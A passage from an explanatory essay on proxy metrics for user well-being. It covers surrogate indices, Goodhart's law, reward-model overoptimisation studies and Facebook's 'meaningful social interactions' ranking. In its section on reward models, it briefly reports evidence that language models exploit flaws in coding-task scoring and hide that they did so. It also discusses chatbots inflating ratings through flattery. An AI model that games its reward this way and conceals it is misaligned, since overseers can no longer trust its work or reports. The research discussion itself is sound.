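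The formula requires a company to estimate the correlation between true effects on the proxy and the outcome, but its records contain only measured effects, which can correlate because they share random error. If one group in an experiment happens to include more contented people, its ratings and its later well-being will both be high. Over many experiments, the measured effects would then correlate even if none of the changes had done anything. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model that separates this shared error from the true effects. A company can also split each experiment's users at random and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other.

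Removing the shared error corrects the covariance estimates but can make the choice of proxy worse. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) compared 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments at Zalando, the online fashion retailer. Suppose one proxy has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and another has 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error gives the correct covariances but shrinks the gap to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. Ranking the two proxies as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

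In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, while the most aggressive correction managed 64.3%. Shared error was informative there because metrics that were correlated across customers also tended to respond to the same product changes. This may not hold for well-being. Contented people might give a chatbot more thumbs-up, but a change that earns thumbs-up through flattery does them no good. Shared error would then favour the wrong proxy, so a company should check with the split-sample method before deciding whether to remove the shared error.

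### Combining proxies with each other and with the outcome

A company can combine several proxies into a weighted average, called a composite proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the composite's quality. The mathematics is the same as for an investor seeking the best return for a given risk, where alignment with the outcome corresponds to return and variance to risk. Two proxies that nearly duplicate each other shouldn't both get a large weight.

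In the example above, suppose the true effects on the two proxies have equal variance and correlate at 0.45, and their noise is unrelated. In the original experiment, the best composite has 22% of its weight on proxy A and scores 0.47, compared with 0.40 for proxy B alone. With sixteen times the sample, the best composite has 67% of its weight on proxy A and scores 0.77. The gains were also modest on 307 real experiments, where the composite scored 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best of its three components and 0.279 for a composite built with an older method.

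*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) found the same tension between sensitivity and alignment in 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments. The metrics that most often detected an effect tended to be the least aligned with the north star metric, the long-term outcome the company wanted. The short-term value of the north star was the best aligned and the least sensitive. The paper's composite metrics were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction.

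Sometimes a company can observe the north star during the experiment, but with too much noise to rely on it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging such experiments by a mixture:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The company should choose *a* so that launching whenever the blended effect is significantly positive does the most for the north star. For reasonably large experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

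(T + (1 + z²)E)⁻¹c

Here T is the covariance matrix of the true effects, E is the covariance matrix of the sampling errors, c lists how each metric's true effects covary with those on the north star, and z is the launch threshold in standard errors. The term with E reduces the weight on noisy metrics. At the common threshold of 1.645, it multiplies E by 3.7, because a noisy metric rarely reaches the threshold. As the experiment grows, E shrinks towards zero and the weight shifts entirely to the north star, because the measured effect on it approaches the true effect.

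Chou applied the rule to 15 experiments at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. With about 5 million members per version, the best blend gave clicks 52% of the weight and plays 48%. With fewer than about 2 million members per version, it used only clicks, and with 25 million, it gave plays about 90% of the weight. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every sample size in the data.

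His simulations also showed that when experiments were judged by the proxy alone, the rule launched changes that did nothing for the north star more often than the 5% of the time the test was meant to allow. Larger experiments made this worse, because a change can increase clicks without increasing plays, and a test with more users is more likely to detect the increase in clicks. A chatbot company with millions of thumbs ratings could likewise become very confident in a change that does nothing for its users' lives.

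### What platforms have found

Netflix ran an early large test of the surrogate index. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates based on the first 14 days of each experiment with results measured at day 63, across 200 experiments and 1,098 new versions. The index was an "autosurrogate", meaning it used only early values of the outcome itself. The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

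This agreement is weak evidence for the index, because about 79% of the day-63 results showed no significant effect, and an index that always reported "no clear effect" would have matched all of those. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at day 63 (the index's precision), and none was significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit (its recall). Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed launches by running about 53% more experiments, and two-week tests would allow many more than that. But the day-63 outcome was an average over the whole period, so it included the same 14 days that the index was based on.

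*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change would affect daily active users six months later. Participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, though they listed exceptions, and that an autosurrogate (the short-term effect on the outcome metric itself) is often hard to beat. They preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones because managers lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it moved.

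They also preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, because they expected hidden common causes in the records. Indices built from user records can still lead to good launch decisions, but their confidence intervals are often too narrow because they leave out the error from failed assumptions. Most platforms have too few long experiments to learn a surrogate from them alone. A surrogate tends to work only for the kind of change it was learned on, so one based on notification experiments may fail for ranking changes. It can also stop working once teams try to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

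### Doing the same for well-being

Platforms calibrate their proxies against business outcomes, mainly retention and revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the measured effect on 18-month revenue. But even a proxy that predicts revenue or retention perfectly may predict well-being poorly. Suppose a proxy has a quality of 0.73 for retention, true effects on retention correlate at 0.2 with true effects on well-being, and the proxy carries no other information about well-being. Its quality for well-being is then 0.73 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15. The 0.2 is hypothetical because nobody has measured that correlation. If it is actually negative, calibrating the proxy better to retention makes it a worse guide to well-being.

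To calibrate a proxy against well-being directly, a platform would first have to measure well-being in its experiments, by asking people the same validated questions before assigning them to a version and again months later. It should include people who have stopped using the product. Sigerson and colleagues note that experiments already over-represent the most active users, and leaving out former users would miss those who quit because a chatbot was making them miserable.

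The surveys would have to be large. Suppose the true effects of ordinary product changes on life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and answers have a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 answers per version, the variance of the true effects is 0.0001 and the noise variance is 0.0008, so true differences make up only 11% of the variance in measured effects between experiments. At Zalando, they made up 10.4% for the north star. Raising the share to 50% would require 80,000 answers per version. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer could reduce the number needed by about a third, if life-satisfaction answers correlated as strongly over several months as the 0.59 found over two weeks.

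A platform would also need many experiments of a similar kind, at least as many as there are proxies in its index and in practice far more. The three published archives whose size Provenzano could verify held between 123 and 307 experiments. Teams stop bad tests early, so such archives contain few harmful changes and provide little evidence on whether a proxy would detect harm.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the closest attempt so far, shows how hard this is. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, randomly assigning each person to one of five new ranking algorithms or to the platforms' own. The new algorithms slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different political parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on well-being. Survey responses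 fell from 16,823 in the first round to 5,700 in the second and 3,739 in the third, or 22% of the original number. At that rate, a company would need about 360,000 people per version to answer the first survey in order to get 80,000 answers to the last.

Experiments can only test a proxy if some of the changes they make affect the long-term outcome. If none of a platform's changes has a measurable effect on well-being, its experiments cannot show which proxy tracks well-being. The platform would have to include some changes large enough to have a measurable effect, such as removing a feature or limiting use.

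Statistical methods can help when outcome data are limited. When only some participants report the outcome, Liu and colleagues propose using surrogates to make the estimate more precise, but switching to an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy if the two differ too much. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) use several completed studies to estimate the probability of a surrogate paradox in a new one. They tested their method on schizophrenia trials, but a company could use it to estimate the risk that a version of its AI system with better ratings leaves users worse off.

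A company that can't run hundreds of long experiments can still learn from a few. The workshop's participants agreed that even one long experiment can test how well an existing surrogate predicts long-term effects, although learning a new surrogate takes many more. The best change to test first would be a large one that the company already expects to affect its users' lives, such as giving a chatbot memory or a more affectionate personality. The company would then survey the well-being of users with and without the change six months later.

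## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised hard?

Calibration shows how a proxy related to well-being in past experiments, most of which changed a product only slightly. If a company then trains a system to maximise the proxy, that relationship can weaken or reverse. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: selection on noise, extreme cases, mistaken causes and gaming by other people.

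### Selection on noise

Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a chatbot and picks the one whose users report the highest well-being. Each version's score is its true effect plus an error, perhaps because its respondents happened to be unusually cheerful. If true effects and errors follow independent normal distributions, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Its expected true effect is this score multiplied by the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true effects. That share is one half here, so the expected true effect is only about 1.8. The rest of the expected score is error, because picking the highest score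 favours versions with large positive errors as well as large true effects.

The company should still choose the winning version, since one picked at random would have an expected value of 0. Testing more versions also helps users, even though the shortfall grows. The best of 10,000 versions would have an expected score of 5.4 and an expected true value of 2.7. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 blog post in which Scott Garrabrant introduced the four mechanisms, describes this one as the most benign and the hardest to avoid. To get an unbiased estimate, the company can survey a fresh sample of the winning version's users, whose answers played no part in the choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this kind of shortfall is an ordinary result of using an imperfect measure and has little to do with Goodhart's law.

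### Heavy-tailed errors

The result depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose one version in a thousand has a quirk that adds 10 points to its score whatever it does for users, such as telling a good joke just before the survey appears. Among 100 versions, the chance that any has the quirk is only about 10%, and the winner's expected true value falls from 1.8 to 1.6. Among 10,000 versions, about ten have the quirk and one of them is almost certain to win. The winner's expected true value is then about 1.1, so users are worse off than if only 100 versions had been tested.

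When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors become rare so slowly that a harder search keeps finding larger ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, selecting ever more strictly on the proxy brings the expected true value back to its average before selection.

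El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough limit on how selectively a proxy can be used when its errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no proxy for well-being comes close to that.

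These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the goal even when the two are correlated. But they also construct a case where errors are heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum. Flattery might behave like this if the replies that inflate ratings most also serve users worst.

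Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

### Extreme cases, mistaken causes and gaming

Suppose a wellness assistant has data on people who sleep five to eight hours a night, and among them each extra hour goes with a better mood. If it extends this trend in a straight line and maximises predicted mood, it will tell everyone to sleep fourteen hours, even though its model was accurate within the range of its data. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons for such failures. The model may have been too simple, so that a curve looked like a line, or the process may change beyond some point (someone who sleeps fourteen hours may be ill). *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the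 problem to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that a sharp change in behaviour is hard to anticipate.

Even a small increase in a proxy can fail to improve well-being if the proxy predicts well-being without causing it. Contented people write cheerful messages, so cheerful messages predict well-being. A chatbot could make messages more cheerful by changing the subject whenever a user mentions something sad, but this wouldn't improve anyone's life. Garrabrant points out that the problem arises only when someone intervenes to change the proxy. A company that only looked for the users with the most cheerful messages would still find contented people.

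People with goals of their own can game a metric. If a feed promotes posts that a model expects to leave readers feeling connected, marketers will learn to write posts that trigger that prediction. Within the company, a team whose bonuses depend on a survey can send it on a good day. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some distortion of this kind unavoidable. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the metric secret, but that would prevent users from disputing it.

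### Would governments manipulate happiness statistics?

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer made a similar argument about national policy in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007). In their view, people have had little reason to distort happiness surveys because little depended on the results. Once a government tries to maximise national happiness, it has an incentive to pick the most flattering indicator or leave unhappy groups out of the sample, much as governments have manipulated unemployment figures. Citizens could also answer strategically, for example by reporting misery to attract public spending. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and improve political institutions, and leave the decisions to voters.

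The worry about governments is more convincing than the one about citizens. A single answer among thousands barely moves an average, so few people would bother to lie unless a campaign organised them or their own benefits depended on the result. A government can change the definition or the sample with a single decision, although an independent statistical office makes this harder.

A technology company usually has no such office, and decides for itself whom to ask, when to ask and whether to publish the answers. The objection is therefore a good reason to have outsiders collect the data, but a weaker reason to keep the existing targets, since people game clicks and watch time too.

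### How the failure resembles overfitting

A statistical model that is too flexible for the amount of data it has learns chance features of its training examples. Its score on those examples keeps improving while its performance on new ones gets worse, which is called overfitting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, as does *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The training score is the proxy and performance on new data is the goal. In overfitting, as when other proxies are over-optimised, some optimisation helps and too much hurts, so stopping early can be a remedy.

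Collecting more data reduces only the errors that come from sampling. If the company with 100 chatbot versions surveys four times as many people, the variance of the errors falls from 1 to 0.25. The winner's expected score is then 2.8 and its expected true value 2.2, and with unlimited respondents both would be 2.5. But if the errors arise entirely because people's answers partly reflect how flattered they feel, a larger survey would only measure the flattery more precisely, and the winner's expected true value would stay at 1.8. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) likewise distinguishes estimation error, which comes from finite data, from misspecification, where the objective itself differs from what the developers want.

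Test data have the same limitation. Developers detect overfitting by holding some examples back from training and scoring the model on them afterwards. If those examples are thumbs ratings, the test can show that a chatbot pleases new users as much as those whose ratings it was trained on, but not whether pleasing them is good for them.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an AI system optimises a proxy that covers only some of those attributes.

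One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and community well-being, which are the hardest to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

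| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Part-way | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity. After a certain point, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain in the proxy.

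The proof that the omitted attributes end at their minimum is short. If one of them were still above it, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. This holds for any algorithm and any choice of attributes, under these conditions:

- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
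- More of any attribute in the proxy always raises the proxy score.
- Every attribute uses up resources, so reducing one always makes room for another.
- The system settles at a point where the proxy is as high as it can be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that true value eventually falls below any given level. This requires that people value every attribute and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The set of possible worlds at or above any given level of value must also be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. One way to meet this condition is for each further increase in an attribute to add less value, or use more resources, than the last. In the table, the floor of zero stops true value from falling below 14.1.

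For well-being, the condition about resources is the most doubtful. It fits anything that competes for a user's time, since an hour spent on a feed can't be spent with friends. It fits less well when an omitted attribute supports the proxy. If people who sleep well also have better conversations online, keeping them awake doesn't free any resources that would improve those conversations. The model also doesn't predict how quickly the damage occurs.

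### The case against proxy optimisation

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts much of this conclusion but rejects the compactness condition. He argues that the condition is in one way too weak, because an attribute may reach its floor before much harm is done. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy covers only happiness. Optimisation starts from 2 units of each and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the original total of 4. He argues that the condition is also too strong, because it excludes every view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

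Neth replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Whenever Actual Balance holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommender in the table satisfies the condition. If well-being fell to zero, the other three attributes could reach at most 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, below the starting total of 18.8.

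Neth concludes that a function that captured everything of value would be too complicated to write down, and that anyone who makes decisions by maximising a simpler one is relying on a proxy that will eventually fail. He applies this argument to policies that focus on GDP, cost-benefit analysis and the metrics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

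The argument is valid, but anyone who accepts Actual Balance, for example by agreeing that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing all close relationships, has already accepted most of the conclusion. That premise is plausible for relationships or health, but less so for the diversity of a feed. The argument also concerns the end of the optimisation process, and a company that raises a metric by 2% may be nowhere near it. Neth allows that proxies can improve things in the short run and might be fine "if you don't optimize too hard". A chatbot also influences its users' friendships without controlling them, although Neth thinks it unwise to count on such limits. His criticism is strong against maximising a fixed well-being score without restraint, but it doesn't rule out giving such a score a modest weight. It also applies to engagement, which leaves out far more than a well-being score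 does.

### How far can a reward model be pushed?

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

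One method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far selection moves the outputs from those of the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed a simple curve:

true reward = d(α − βd)

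The constant α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = α ÷ (2β) = 5, and falls back to zero when d = α ÷ β = 10.

| Responses to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 10⁴⁴ | 10 | 0 |

These constants are only illustrative, and the experiments stopped at 60,000 responses. With a cruder proxy, β is larger and true reward starts to fall much sooner. If β were 0.3, true reward would peak at about 43 responses.

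Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores, present from the start, mainly to selection on noise. They attribute the later decline in gold scores mainly to extreme cases. Larger reward models and more data both helped. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a similar curve, with d(α − β log d) in place of d(α − βd).

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well when GPT-4 judges the answers. Longer answers are known to fool judges, but correcting for length did not solve the problem.

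Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the best attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support risks overoptimisation. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, while a linear function of M explained 57%. Log M did almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

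All three studies used an AI model to judge what was good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of error, the gap between what human raters choose and what they want. That gap is probably more important for well-being. Users' approval of a chatbot could keep rising after its effect on their lives had begun to worsen. The researchers also thought the models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. Neth cites more recent evidence that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks and hide that they have done so.

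### Defences and where they fail

A company can reduce error by averaging several metrics. Averaging four proxies with independent errors works as well as surveying four times as many people, and raises the true value of the top-scoring of 100 versions from 1.8 to 2.2. Developers similarly combine several reward models into an ensemble. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduces the exploitation of flaws in the reward but does not eliminate it. Averaging can't correct for something that all the metrics omit. Four ratings taken at the end of a conversation all leave out what happens a month later, so metrics with different omissions are more useful together than several similar ones.

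Stopping early works if someone can tell when true value has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could, because they had the gold model. Neth points out that a company would need to know only the direction of the change, but even this is difficult. If a chatbot takes six months to affect people's friendships, its developers will have overshot by six months before they see anything, and they may attribute the change to the economy or the time of year. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

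Developers can also limit how much the system changes, commonly by reducing the reward as the system's KL divergence from the original model grows. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, with no measurable further benefit. It can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one reply in a million has a flaw that earns it a score of 5,000. A chatbot that learned to give such a reply once in a thousand would raise its average score by about 5, at a divergence of only 0.006. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.11. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents this. Survey answers from 0 to 10 have such a limit, but a model's predictions of them may not unless developers impose one.

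Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a limit on the system's effects instead. If the system must leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was, any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. However, the system would have to recognise those attributes to leave them alone, and designers usually omit attributes because they can't measure them. Updating the proxy regularly also helps in their model, provided the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

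Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the company picks at random from the top 10% of its chatbot versions. The expected true value is about 1.2, less than the 1.8 from choosing the best of 100 when errors are normally distributed. But if one version in a thousand has the 10-point quirk, only 1% of the acceptable versions have it, and the expected value hardly changes. With 10,000 versions to choose from, satisficing gives an expected value of 1.2, slightly better than the 1.1 from picking the winner.

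Satisficing protects only if the threshold is modest. Kwa and colleagues show that raising the threshold indefinitely leads to the same collapse as maximising, and a team that has met its threshold will be tempted to raise it. Satisficing also does little about what the proxy leaves out. If most chatbots that score well do so by taking up their users' evenings, one chosen at random from that group probably does too.

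## What happened when companies optimised for satisfaction or well-being?

Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI tried to make their products serve users better, but they had nothing like the "gold" model that Gao and colleagues used to check true reward. Most of the evidence on the results comes from the companies' own statements and, for Facebook, from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

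### Facebook's goal

In *Hard Questions* (December 2017), Ginsberg and Burke summarised the research on social media and well-being for Facebook, where both worked. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling, from active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends. In one experiment, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. A study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University found that people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger for exchanges with close friends, and broadcasting status updates wasn't enough.

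A month later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, described the aim as connecting with people more and consuming media in isolation less.

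The company also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on the internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives were compatible, since more conversation between friends could benefit both users and the company. But if the feed produced more conversation of a kind that did users no good, it could help the company without helping users.

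### From the goal to a formula

Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would count the interactions that people reported as meaningful, and that it had long surveyed a panel of thousands about what they saw. In his Partnership on AI post, Stray inferred that the company had trained a model to predict the panel's answers and added the predictions to the ranking formula. The documents disclosed later describe a cruder method, in which staff gave each type of interaction a fixed number of points and the News Feed favoured posts likely to earn many of them.

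Metz explains in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, for CNN, how staff chose the points in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more original posts people would then write. The points therefore depended partly on what would get people to post more, which was a concern for the company but not necessarily for users.

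| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 (Metz); 5 or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of about five different words could count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times as much as a like at full value.

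If interactions between friends count in full, a baby photo with 40 likes and 3 comments from friends earns 40 + (3 × 30) = 130 points. A post about immigration that leads strangers to write 20 comments to one another earns 20 × 9 = 180 points, even if the comments are insults, because the formula gave an insult as many points as a message of congratulation.

The proxy departed most from the research behind it in how it scored interactions. Ginsberg and Burke had described the benefits of talking to people one knows, not of arguing with strangers. Facebook's own survey found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words added could still earn 30 points.

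### The 5% fall in time spent

On 31 January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that its changes had reduced time spent on the platform by about 50 million hours a day. That averages about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Fortune (2018) put the fall at roughly 5%.

This figure came from changes Facebook made in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos. People often attribute it to the new ranking system, which Facebook didn't announce until the following January. Reports disagree about what happened next. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time on the platform declined, as the company had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that recorded an increase in time spent looking at the News Feed. Either result would be weak evidence about well-being, because amount of use is a poor proxy for it.

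### What Facebook's staff found

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One post about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, with many of the comments coming from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019, researchers reported that one Polish party's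 social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

These findings are good evidence that publishers and politicians had learned to game the metric, but weaker evidence that the metric harmed users. BuzzFeed and the parties had their own reasons to blame the algorithm, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. None of the findings measured well-being. The summer 2018 surveys came closest, but they asked people about their feeds rather than about their lives.

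### How the weights changed

Facebook responded quickly when optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) hurt the business. In April 2018, staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, they had identified 11 countries where the feed would use a mix of MSI and video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer got people to open Facebook more often.

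Fixes for divisive content took longer. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting how far posts spread beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Colleagues later focused on a part of the algorithm that boosted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

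Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had introduced MSI in the name of well-being, but its chief executive was now treating a fall in MSI as a reason not to make the feed less harmful. ABC News (2021) reported Haugen's claim that employees' bonuses also depended on the metric. Stray had recommended judging teams by a well-being metric, but tying bonuses to such a metric gives staff a reason to defend it even if it is a poor proxy.

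Facebook changed the weights of its emoji reactions several times. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook began counting a reaction emoji as five likes in 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singled out anger, although the weight applied to all five new reactions, including "love" and "haha". Facebook later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and, in autumn 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the reactions at 0 to 2 points as of September 2020.

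In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. A year later the company, by then called Meta, was also moving away from the focus on friends. It planned to compete with TikTok by using AI to recommend more content from people users didn't follow, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022). Watching videos, which Zuckerberg had called too passive in 2018, already took up more than half of people's time on the Facebook app.

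### Meta's reply

After Haugen testified to Congress, Zuckerberg defended the 2018 change in a note to staff, which GoLocalProv published in *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He said the company had made the change because research suggested it was right for people's well-being, even though it knew they would spend less time on Facebook. He also called the idea that Facebook promoted anger for profit "deeply illogical", saying that advertisers don't want to appear next to angry posts.

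A few weeks earlier, Clegg (2021), who ran Facebook's global affairs, had denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't show indifference. A spokeswoman told CNN that likes, comments and shares had already counted towards a post's ranking before 2018, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of the new formula before launch.

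These replies reasonably defend the company's motives, but they don't show that the change helped users. On the day of Zuckerberg's note, Bejar (2021) wrote to him in *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* that there was a critical gap between how the company approached harm and how users experienced it. Bejar, who had returned to Facebook two years earlier, also said he believed that its leaders cared deeply about users.

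Stray considers the lack of public evaluation the biggest weakness of Facebook's effort. The idea that more "meaningful" interactions would improve well-being came from earlier studies of active and passive use, and the company never published a test of whether its own changes had that effect.

### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

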